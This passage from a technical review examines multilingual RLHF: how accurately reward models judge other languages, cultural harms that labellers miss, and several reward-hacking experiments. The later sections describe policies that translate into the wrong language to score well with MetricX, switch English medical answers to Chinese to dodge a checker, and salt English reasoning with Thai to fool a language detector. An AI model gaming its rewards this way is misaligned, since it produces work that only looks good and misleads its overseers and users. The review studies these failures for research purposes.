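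All these values are invented. Gao and colleagues found no clean relationship between α and β and the amount of preference data, so there is no way to work out either value for Hausa from the number of Hausa comparisons in a dataset.

The overshoot also depends on how far the policy moves in the other language. Developers usually measure KL divergence as an average over their training prompts. If nearly all of those are in English, the policy may reach *d* = 2 on English prompts while its Hausa answers hardly change. In Hausa, the policy would then be near the start of the curve, where the gain is small but positive. It would overshoot there only if it were trained on Hausa prompts or if the changes learned in English carried over. Reward hacking learned in English could carry over too. For example, a policy that had learned to refuse every sensitive question in English might do the same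 in Hausa, although no Hausa text had been scored. More Hausa comparisons would not necessarily prevent this, because the hacking would have happened in English.

### Harms that the labels miss

People who label preference data can only mark harms they recognise. For the Aya Red-teaming dataset, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language and to label each prompt as a global or a local harm. A global harm is recognised as harmful in any context, such as a request for help with suicide. Fully understanding a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, and someone who doesn't know this might take the prompt for a clumsy question about school policy.

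About a third of the 7,419 prompts involve local harms. The share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. In English it is 42%, higher than in Hindi, Russian or Spanish. These numbers depend on what the writers thought of, so they don't measure how common each kind of harm is. But they show that English has many local harms, which a reward model trained on English labels may learn as if they were universal.

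A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can end up barely penalising a harm that few labellers know about. Suppose 100 people compare an answer containing a caste-based slur with the same answer without it. Five know the word and choose the clean answer, and the other 95 choose at random. The clean answer gets about 52.5% of the votes, which gives it a reward only 0.1 points higher. If everyone knew the slur and 95% chose the clean answer, the difference would be 2.9 points. Casper and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. RLHF usually treats disagreement between labellers as noise, so the majority prevails even when the minority knows more.

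The language of the data doesn't show whose norms it contains, though. A dataset entirely in English could still draw on several cultures. About half of the contractors OpenAI reported working with on InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, according to Casper and colleagues, and some of them would probably have recognised the prompt about the Badjao at once. But prompts written mostly in English may rarely raise such subjects, and OpenAI selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements. With that kind of selection, even a dataset in twenty languages could apply one company's rules in all of them.

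Some evidence also indicates that global and local harms are less separate than their definitions imply. Aakanksha and colleagues found that training only on local harms reduced global ones too, and by more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. GPT-4 both chose the preferred responses for this training and judged the results, so it could have missed the same harms in both steps. The prompts tested harmful compliance, so the result may not apply to toxic continuations.

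When a policy learns norms that its users don't share, the outcome may be as bad for them as reward hacking, but the policy has not exploited an error in how the reward model learned from its labels. The data never included information about those users' norms, so a larger reward model or a stronger KL penalty would not solve the problem.

### The claim and its sources

Lucas and colleagues state the expectation as fact in their position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They write that reward hacking and distribution shift "are amplified in multilingual settings", citing Casper and colleagues and Gao and colleagues.

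Neither source shows that English preference data make the two problems worse. Casper and colleagues surveyed problems with feedback, reward models and policies, but they ran no experiments and reported no findings about languages other than English. They do discuss labellers' nationalities and the loss of minority views, which supports the concern about norms. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and models and did not compare languages. Both works are good evidence that the two problems exist. On a generous reading, Lucas and colleagues cited them only for that, but then their claim that English data make the problems worse has no cited source.

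Lucas and colleagues' position paper mainly offers evidence that reward models judge low-resource languages at chance level, so they argue that RLHF "has no gradient to follow". If that is right, policies should have little to exploit in those languages, and reward hacking should be rarer there. This is compatible with the claim that English preference data makes reward hacking worse only if the two claims apply to different languages, or if the scores look random against the labels but still follow some other pattern.

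Shen and colleagues, who reported the accuracy figures, trained their reward model on Anthropic's comparisons translated into every language they tested, so the low-resource languages had as many examples as English. Accuracy in those languages was still at chance, which Shen and colleagues attributed to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining. Poor translation is another possible cause, because the same machine translation system produced all the text and probably made more mistakes in languages such as Kamba and Igbo than in French. Either way, the result is weak evidence that English preference data in particular is at fault, because the preference data was multilingual.

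Their direct test of pretraining was also less conclusive than they suggest. They compared Llama 2 with a version pretrained further on multilingual text, after giving both the same safety training. The further pretraining lowered the rate of harmful responses by 2.4 points in both low-resource languages (from 70.6% to 68.2%) and high-resource languages, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

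Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy figures need independent replication, and they name three results that would refute their view that pretraining is the bottleneck:

- A reward model trained only on high-resource languages turns out to be just as accurate in low-resource ones.
- RLHF with translated comparisons reduces harm as much as building safety into pretraining does.
- Better ways of splitting text into tokens close the accuracy gap on their own.

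These are fair tests of the bottleneck, but none would show whether reward hacking is worse in other languages. To find out, researchers would have to train policies in several languages and track true quality in each.

### What languages share inside a model

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a multilingual model may not treat a new language as unfamiliar text. It uses the same weights for every language and can learn to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly. If a Hausa insult and its English translation produce the same internal state, the reward model gives them the same score, even if all its training comparisons were in English.

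Sharing between languages could also be partial. Suppose an English insult changes the reward model's internal state enough to lower the score by 3 points, while the same insult in Hausa has a fifth of that effect and lowers it by 0.6. If nothing else differed, the reward model would still rank a clean Hausa answer above the insulting one. But the two scores would be closer together, which slows training, and an irrelevant feature that adds 1 point to the insulting answer's score could reverse the order.

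Safety research suggests that models share representations across languages, but only partly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Sparse Weight Editing, which uses a single linear transformation to move a model's representations of harmful text in low-resource languages to where its safety training takes effect. This made attacks less successful across eight languages, with almost no effect on general reasoning. The representations must have a similar structure for such a simple adjustment to work, though the adjustment would have been unnecessary if they were already in the right place.

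Toxicity detection also provides evidence that models only partly share representations across languages. One study in the same review found that translating text into English before classifying it worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. Translation would not help if the classifier's representations were fully shared. LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment suggests partial sharing too, because their reward model was less accurate on text translated into other well-resourced languages but still better than guessing.

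The assumption that safety learned in a high-resource language will carry over to others is dangerous and largely untested, according to Krasnodębska and colleagues. The assumption that it will not carry over needs testing just as much. Researchers can measure how much a reward model shares between languages by giving it the same pairs of answers in each language and comparing its accuracy.

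## How well do reward models judge other languages?

Most reward models judge other languages less accurately than English. In well-resourced languages, the best recent ones score only about 1 to 3 points lower than in English. There is much less evidence on low-resource languages, and the best-known figure comes from a single experiment.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the standard test, *M-RewardBench*, by translating the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese as two. They used Google Translate and removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". That left about 2,870 items per language, of which 736 test safety. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model is right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gets 50%.

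They chose 25 models for testing, although their full results list 23. The models were of three types:

- Generative judges are general-purpose language models that read both responses and name the better one.
- Classifier reward models give each response a score, as in standard RLHF.
- DPO-trained models imply a reward through the probabilities they give to each response.

Generative judges did about 3% worse on average than in English, and the other two types over 8% worse. The largest drop was 6% for a generative judge and more than 13% for each of the other types. Averages also hide large differences between languages:

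| Model | Type | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Generative | 75.5% | French, 77.6% | Korean, 73.2% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Classifier | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |
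| Qwen 1.5 4B | DPO | 53.3% | Turkish, 54.9% | Vietnamese, 50.9% |

Some of the generative judges are very large models, but size doesn't fully explain why the generative judges were steadier across languages. Llama 3 8B, a small one, stayed between 59% and 64% accuracy in every language, although its accuracy was low enough that it had little room to fall.

On the safety pairs, the ten best models lost an average of about 5.7 points, calculated from the results for each model (the paper reports 5.96). GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.2 points. The three classifier and DPO models among the ten lost 3.4, 11.5 and 11.7, while one generative judge, Llama 3 70B, gained 2.9. These pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusing a harmful request over complying with it, and answering a harmless request over refusing it, but they don't test toxic continuations.

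Across all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), and it tended to be higher in languages with more data. But *Lost in Translation* (2026), which reused the same language list, points out that none of the languages counts as low-resource, and it added Kazakh for that reason. M-RewardBench therefore doesn't measure how accurate reward models are in low-resource languages such as Hausa.

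### Verdicts that change with the language

A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages and still make different choices on many of the same response pairs. Suppose it is right on 80% of the pairs in English and 80% in Hindi. If it gets 8% of the pairs right only in English and another 8% right only in Hindi, its choices differ on 16% of them.

Gureja and colleagues measured this consistency with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

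$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if they were unrelated. In the example, *p*ₒ is 84%. If the verdicts were unrelated and each was right 80% of the time, both would be right on 64% of the pairs and both wrong on 4%, so *p*ₑ is 68% and κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that the reward model always made the same choice in both languages.

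No model reached 1, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% versus 71.8%), but Llama's choices depended less on the language. Most disagreements were about ordinary chat, where the better response is partly a matter of taste. The generative judges disagreed less on safety and reasoning.

### How much of the drop comes from translation?

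Bad translations may cause some of the drop in accuracy from English. When Gureja and colleagues translated the benchmark again with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that is generally worse than Google Translate, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower. That difference is almost as large as the average drop from English for generative judges. Google Translate makes mistakes too, so the benchmark may overstate how badly reward models judge well-written text in these languages. It may also understate the problem, because translated English contains few of the slang terms and local insults that native speakers use.

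Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the translated pairs to check whether the original English verdicts still held. They agreed with those verdicts 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after Gureja and colleagues refined the data. In most of the disputed cases, a native speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels.

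The higher agreement may therefore be partly due to everyone having accepted the same rules. In one Indonesian item in the paper, a user asks how to make a tea from valerian root or kava to relieve anxiety. One response refuses and the other gives instructions. Someone who prefers the instructions may have understood the translation but disagree that the request is dangerous.

### Newer reward models

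The gap has narrowed since 2024. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, tested generative judges that write out their reasoning before they choose a response:

| Model | English | 23 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1% | 67.3% | 4.7 points |
| RM-R1 32B | 90.9% | 88.0% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 points |
| R3 14B (Qwen3 trained on English judgements) | 91.0% | 88.1% | 2.9 points |
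| mR3 14B (Qwen3 trained on judgements in 72 languages) | 90.8% | 89.2% | 1.6 points |

The English test includes some items that the translated one leaves out, so differences of about a point may reflect the questions. The last three rows are still informative because they share a base model. Training on English judgements raised the English score and slightly lowered the score in other languages, while training on 72 languages raised both. However, R3 was trained on about 4,000 examples and mR3 on about 100,000, so the choice of languages may not explain the whole difference.

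These judges worked best when both their instructions and their reasoning were in English, even if the text they judged was not. Reasoning in the language of the text lowered accuracy, although training improved accuracy most in this setting. The judges' good results in other languages may therefore depend partly on reasoning in English, which a classifier reward model can't do explicitly because it gives a score without writing anything.

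Recent classifiers nevertheless do well. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained only on English preference data, but it was built on Qwen3 8B, a multilingual model. In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), it averages 88.2% on M-RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original test. It scores 90% to 91% in six western European languages, so it must average about 87% in the other 17. *CROCO* gives no English score, so the remaining gap between English and the other languages is unknown. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other classifiers reach about 90% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the benchmark, compared with 80.3% for GPT-4o. The advantage generative judges had in 2024 therefore doesn't seem to be inherent to that type of reward model.

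A reward model's scores need to vary between answers as well as be accurate, because scores that barely differ would slow reinforcement learning. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott plotted Skywork's scores for one model's answers in seven European languages. The average score differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while the scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. This is some evidence that scores don't bunch together outside English, at least in well-resourced languages. However, the spread combines answers to different prompts, and training depends on the differences between answers to the same prompt.

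Other reward models may score the same content higher in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tests four of them on parallel text in 23 languages and reports a bias in favor of lower-resource languages. Such a bias would matter if a policy could raise its score by switching languages.

These accuracy figures don't measure whether a model can recognise toxic text, which Anugraha and colleagues tested in 27 languages using RTP-LX, a toxicity dataset. Qwen3 14B had an F1 of 78.4, which rose to 90.2 after the mR3 training. The older Qwen2.5 14B had 91.3 without that training, although it was 11 points less accurate than Qwen3 on M-RewardBench. A reward model's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges toxicity. The published averages combine English with the other languages, so they don't show whether toxicity is harder to recognise outside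 English.

### Cultural knowledge

A translated benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can apply English-language judgements to other languages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built CARB to test whether reward models recognise what is appropriate in ten cultures, each represented by one language. Its 8,576 prompts cover common knowledge, values, language use and safety. For each prompt, the reward model picks the best of four responses, so guessing gets 25%. The best generative judge, with 235 billion parameters, scored 76.5%, and the best classifier scored 73.0%.

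The safety prompts came from RTP-LX and another multilingual toxicity dataset, so this is one of the more relevant tests for toxicity. The leading reward models of both types did consistently well on these prompts and had the most trouble with values. But the researchers produced the wrong responses by giving language models mismatched cultural references, and such responses may be easier to spot than a fluent reply with a veiled insult. The ten languages include Thai and Vietnamese, but none with very little text available.

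Zhang, Chen and colleagues then checked what the scores depended on, using 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For example, a response might say that guests at a Chinese wedding give money in red envelopes. Changing "red" to "white" makes it badly wrong, because white envelopes are for funerals. Rephrasing the sentence or leaving out the word "Chinese" should make little difference to the score. The best reward models' scores changed most in response to errors like the white envelopes, but the weaker models' scores changed more with wording, language or cultural labels.

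The same study tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a trained policy performs. The researchers trained a policy with reinforcement learning against each of 17 reward models and measured its performance on cultural tasks. M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in performance, while CARB accuracy explained more than 60%. CARB had an advantage because it resembles the final tasks more closely. None of the tasks measured toxicity. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high M-RewardBench score as proof that RLHF will work well in a language. Gureja and colleagues also leave open whether their scores predict a trained policy's performance.

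Training on data that includes cultural comparisons can considerably improve a reward model's cultural judgement. RM-R1 7B, an existing generative judge, scored 54.6% on CARB and 75.5% after retraining on such data. A new method that makes a judge write down cultural criteria before choosing reached 78.8% with a model of the same size, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the data.

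### The claim of chance accuracy

The often repeated claim that reward models do no better than chance in low-resource languages is based on one table by Shen and colleagues. Their experiment covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). They machine-translated Anthropic's English comparisons into the other nine languages with NLLB 1.3B and trained one reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, on the mixture.

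The reward model was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. A method for strengthening reward models with contrasting instructions raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. Even the high-resource figure is modest compared with the 72.3% that Miao and colleagues' standard Llama 2 reward model scored on English harmlessness comparisons, although the two tests may not be equally hard.

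Shen and colleagues then trained Llama 2 itself. They first fine-tuned it on translated examples of safe responses and then used PPO against the reward model, with a KL penalty. To test the result, they gave it harmful requests, translated its answers back into English and had GPT-4 label each one as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers after removing the irrelevant ones:

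| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% |

(The paper also lists improvements for the high-resource languages, but they are 3 points larger than these rates imply.)

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the harmful rate twice as much in the high-resource languages as in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of the improvement, raising the rate by 7.4 points in the low-resource languages and 8.6 points in the high-resource ones.

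Shen and colleagues suspected that the reward model was to blame and found that it did no better than chance in low-resource languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning did slightly more harm in the languages where the reward model was better than chance. RLHF in English also failed, raising the English harmful rate of a model fine-tuned only on that language from 43% to 60%. That comparison involved no machine-translated training data or low-resource language.

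Random scores don't push a policy in a consistent direction, so the increase in harmful answers in low-resource languages suggests that the reward model's errors followed a pattern or that changes learned in other languages carried over. Poor training settings could also have caused the failure in both groups. The published tables don't show whether the reward score rose as the answers became more harmful, so it is unclear whether this was reward hacking.

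The harmful rates are also imprecise. After supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the translated data, an average of only about 24% to 38% of the answers in each group of languages were relevant. With 100 prompts, a rate of 78% might be based on about 24 answers, with a standard error of more than 8 percentage points. But the rate rose in all ten languages after reinforcement learning, so small samples are unlikely to explain the whole change.

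### Pretraining, translation or a weak model?

Fine-tuning on Kamba alone did not lower the harmful rate even in Kamba. The rate was 74% before training, 75% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after RLHF. This fits Shen and colleagues' view that scarce pretraining text is the cause, but the same result would follow if the machine-translated Kamba was too garbled to learn from.

Translation errors in the test pairs are unlikely to be the only reason accuracy fell from 63% to 50%. If a bad translation makes two responses indistinguishable, the reward model can only perform at chance on that pair, so translation would have to erase the difference in practically every pair to lower accuracy that far. Errors in the training data could do more damage by preventing the reward model from learning what distinguishes a good answer in that language. Comparisons written by native speakers would help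 to separate the effect of translation errors from that of a lack of pretraining, but the experiment included none.

The third possibility is that a better model would have done better than chance. Qwen 1.5 4B was close to chance in every language of M-RewardBench, all of them fairly well-resourced, so low accuracy can also reflect a weak reward model. Shen and colleagues' model was 63.3% accurate in high-resource languages, which shows that the language mattered, but not that every reward model would drop to chance in the same languages. They tested one 7-billion-parameter base model from 2023, and several later models are much better at judging text outside English.

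Meta's chat model provides some evidence that pretraining doesn't set a hard limit on how safe a policy can become in low-resource languages. It started from the same pretrained Llama 2, which had little pretraining in those languages, yet its harmful rate in them was 23 points lower than the base model's. However, only 37% of its answers in them were relevant.

M-RewardBench and CARB don't cover languages like Hausa or Kamba, so they can't be used to check the chance-level figure. *Relic* (2025) proposes improving reward models for low-resource Indic languages by showing them a few examples with each response. This approach assumes that reward models trained on high-resource languages have some usable knowledge of the others. Anugraha and colleagues found that native speakers often preferred mR3's explanations to those of existing models, including in very low-resource languages absent from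 its training data, but a model can give a better explanation and still reach the wrong verdict. A proper replication would test several newer base models on text written by native speakers and report accuracy for each language.

### Does training in the target language help?

If English preference data caused the gap, training a reward model on the language it will judge should narrow it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested this with 86,000 English comparisons, which they machine-translated into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, using two multilingual base models with 3 billion parameters, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. In all eight comparisons, the reward model trained on English had a higher average accuracy than the one trained on the target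 language:

| Language tested | Base model | Average, target-language training | Average, English training | Safety, target-language training | Safety, English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama 3.2 | 75.0% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Spanish | Qwen 2.5 | 75.5% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | Llama 3.2 | 73.0% | 79.0% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Italian | Qwen 2.5 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
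| Korean | Llama 3.2 | 67.3% | 71.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Korean | Qwen 2.5 | 68.5% | 72.8% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | Llama 3.2 | 65.6% | 70.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Chinese | Qwen 2.5 | 69.4% | 72.2% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

Reasoning, which includes mathematics and program code, makes up a quarter of each average, and English training had a large advantage there. In Chinese, English training scored 27 points higher than Chinese training on reasoning with Llama and 17 points higher with Qwen, but 14 and 11 points lower on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained reward models would have had the higher average in Chinese, but English training would still have been ahead in the other three languages. Safety is scored separately from reasoning, and English training scored higher on it in every row, by 2.4 points on average.

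This is strong evidence against translating English comparisons to train a separate reward model for a well-resourced language. It is weaker evidence about the language itself, because Hong and colleagues compared original English with machine translations. Korean speakers' judgements of Korean answers might have produced a better Korean reward model, and would have contained information about Korean insults that translation cannot add. The test items were also translations, so they did not measure this knowledge.

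Hong and colleagues suggest that English training works better because it disturbs the base model less. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, combined the five internal states in a matrix and calculated the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values. This share would be 1 if the five states were identical and 0.2 if they were equally long and at right angles to one another. Training on English changed the share least from the base model's, while training on Korean raised it most, making the states more alike.

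This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Similar states could help a reward model apply what it learned in one language to another, but they could also mean that the model has lost details it needs. The measurement compares versions of the same passage, so it doesn't show whether passages with different meanings have become harder to tell apart.

The English-trained reward models were also good enough to train policies. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. With the English reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The English reward model produced a better policy than a target-language reward model did in three languages, and the two tied in Chinese. Another language model judged the answers, and the comparisons tested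 general instruction-following, not toxicity.

Even when English training is the best option available, a reward model can be much less accurate in other languages. ArmoRM 8B, an existing classifier that Hong and colleagues also tested, was 90.4% accurate in English, 80.1% in Spanish, 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese. These drops are much larger than the averages on M-RewardBench, but the two tests used different translations and weighted the categories differently. GPT-4o, for example, scored 79.8% in Chinese on M-RewardBench and 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' test.

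## Is reward hacking worse in languages other than English?

The experiments described here trained policies on translation, medical questions and mathematics, not on reducing toxicity. Most used an automatic checker as the reward instead of a reward model trained on preference data. They therefore bear on RLHF against toxicity only by analogy. They show that policies can exploit weaknesses in how a reward handles language, but they are weaker evidence that the problem is worse in languages with fewer resources.

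### Translating into the wrong language

Reinforcement learning can improve a translation model without example translations if another model scores the output. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Mending the Holes* (2026) with LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. Their scorer was MetricX, a quality estimator trained on human ratings. It scores each translation against its source sentence, from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

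MetricX's input does not include the language the user asked for. When the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, both near the top of the scale.

Liu and colleagues trained the model with three versions of the reward and tested it on 1,414 translation directions, each into or out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese or Swahili. The table gives spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and doesn't depend on a learned scorer.

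| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU, out of the seven | spBLEU, into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| MetricX and a language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 |

When MetricX was the only reward, the policy almost stopped translating into the requested language. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.01 was evidently too low to prevent this.

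The first repair gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. That fixed the language but exposed a second weakness, which is that MetricX also penalizes added material too little. The policy's spBLEU stayed below its starting value, while its score on xCOMET, another learned metric, rose from 65.73 to 70.84 for translations out of the seven languages. A developer who tracked only xCOMET would have thought that training was going well.

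The second repair pairs up words with the same meaning in the source and the translation. Suppose all 10 words in a source sentence have a partner, but only 10 of the 15 words in its translation do. The combined score (F1) is then 0.8. Liu and colleagues multiplied this score by 20 and added it to the MetricX score, so the five extra words would lower the total by 4 points. They also had to mask words in other languages before scoring, because a policy could have got a high alignment score by copying words from the source.

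People confirmed that the repaired reward improved translation. They preferred the trained model's translations from English into Kannada 51% of the time and the original model's 10%, and the rest were ties. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%.

This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it doesn't show that low-resource languages are more vulnerable. With MetricX alone, the average xCOMET score for translations into the seven languages fell from 69.46 to 0.13 out of 100, counting any output in the wrong language as zero. If the seven languages had equal weight, none can have averaged more than about 1 point, so the exploit worked as well for English or Russian as for Swahili. It worked because the reward did not depend on the requested language, and more training data in Swahili would not have supplied that information.

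A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, learned a different exploit, which was to write every translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference. The 8-billion-parameter models never repeated their translations, so the exploits that appear depend on the policy as well as the reward.

### Answering English questions in Chinese

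Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, come closer to the failure that people expect from English preference data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on English medical questions, with a search tool for finding evidence. A checker based on GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or neither. The reward was

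$$R = b\,(1 + \varphi) + P$$

Here *b* measures how well the answer matches a reference answer and whether it is long enough. The checker's verdict φ runs from −1 to 1, and *P* is a penalty for answers that are very short or lack the required format. If the checker finds support for every claim with full confidence, its verdict doubles *b*. If it finds that the evidence contradicts every claim, *b* adds nothing to the reward.

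The policy learned one shortcut after another. First its answers shrank from 394 characters to 130, since shorter answers make fewer claims that the evidence can contradict. A penalty for short answers brought the length back up to 216 characters, but the policy then stopped searching for evidence on 98% of questions. A bonus for searching fixed that but made the answers shorter again. When the researchers limited the number of steps according to each question's difficulty, the policy gave 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, although its training data was all in English.

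Ji and colleagues think that Chinese answers got about as much reward as English ones for matching the reference, while a checker with English instructions found fewer contradictions in them. Under their formula, switching to Chinese could raise the reward even if the Chinese answer matched none of the English reference. If both answers are long enough, *b* is about 0.22 for an English answer with a word overlap of 0.2 and about 0.17 for a Chinese answer with no overlap. The Chinese answer gets a higher reward if its multiplier, 1 + φ, is more than 1.3 times the English answer's. For example, if φ is 0 for the English answer and 0.4 for the Chinese one, the rewards are 0.22 and 0.23.

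This calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. To confirm it, researchers would have to give the checker the same answers in both languages and compare its verdicts.

Adding an instruction to always respond in English and training again from the start removed the Chinese answers. The retrained policy's overlap with the reference answers was 0.203, close to the earlier policy's 0.214 on its English answers. The earlier policy could evidently still answer medical questions in English, even though it had switched to Chinese for some answers.

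The exploit depended heavily on the combination of policy and checker, though each configuration had only one training run. It did not appear with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B, or when Ji and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small classifier built on PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical articles. This classifier probably understands much less Chinese than GPT-4o-mini, but it may have been harder to exploit because it couldn't interpret Chinese at all. If it labelled the Chinese claims as neither supported nor contradicted, the policy would have had no reason to switch to Chinese. That would fit the earlier distinction between scores that carry no information and scores with errors that a policy can exploit.

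English speakers lost out here. A checker's weakness in one language can therefore harm users of another if the policy can choose which language to write in and can write well in the one the checker judges poorly. Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of Chinese in pretraining, while a policy that could barely write Kamba would be unlikely to earn much reward by switching to it. This exploit may work best in languages that the policy writes fluently and the reward model judges badly, which are not necessarily the ones with the least data.

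The same thing could happen with toxicity. If a reward model recognised insults in English but missed them in Indonesian, a policy might learn to switch an insult into Indonesian instead of removing it. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found a bias towards lower-resource languages in four reward models, which would add to the incentive.

### Passing a language detector

Reasoning models often write their working in English even when the question is in another language, and ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics can strengthen this tendency. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B to reason in six languages, then trained it further with a reward for correct answers alone. Across five languages other than English, the share of responses with reasoning in the requested language fell from 99.4% to 8.7%. Accuracy hardly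 changed (61.4% before and 60.5% after), so a developer who measured only correct answers would not have noticed the switch in language.

To remedy this, training can also reward the right language, but a simple bonus gives the model a new way to earn reward. Li and colleagues at first gave 0.7 for a correct answer and up to 0.3 for using the requested language. A wrong answer in French could then earn 0.3, and wrong answers did receive the bonus. In the next phase of training, they gave the language bonus only for correct answers. The final model used the requested language 99.8% of the time and was correct 60.1% of the time.

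A policy can also exploit the way a language reward identifies the language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* when they reproduced M-Thinker, an earlier training method. M-Thinker rewards correct answers and responses in the right language, and it adds a score from a stronger model for how well the reasoning aligns across languages. An automatic language detector assigns one language to the whole response.

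One response to a Thai mathematics question mixed Thai with English and Chinese, often within a single line. The detector classified it as Thai with a probability above 99.99%. The answer was correct, but the working would be hard for a Thai reader to follow. Wang and colleagues believe the policy kept reasoning in English and Chinese, where it was stronger, to score well with the judging model, and added enough Thai to pass the detector.

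A simpler method that used the same kind of detector but not the judging model's score mostly avoided the problem. The detector's weakness seems to have mattered only when another part of the reward made it worth exploiting. A reward that is safe alone may therefore become hackable when developers add another term.

Wang and colleagues' method checks the language of each line. At first, a correct response gets the language bonus if 10% of its lines are in the target language. The threshold rises by a step, up to 95%, whenever at least 90% of correct responses meet it. They also checked whether the policy had learned to put its English in a few long lines. The longest lines were longer than under M-Thinker, but a separate model detected mixed languages in at most 1.6% of them.

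The results by language don't fit the expectation that well-resourced languages are safer. The table shows M-Thinker's results on MMATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A correct response counts as "correct and in the language" if at least 90% of its lines are in the target language.

| Language | Correct, 4B model | Correct and in the language, 4B model | Correct, 8B model | Correct and in the language, 8B model |
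|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.5% | 10.1% | 41.6% | 33.2% |
| Portuguese | 36.4% | 23.7% | 41.2% | 36.4% |
| Japanese | 35.7% | 29.2% | 36.6% | 35.1% |
| Korean | 32.4% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Thai | 35.1% | 26.1% | 36.8% | 33.1% |

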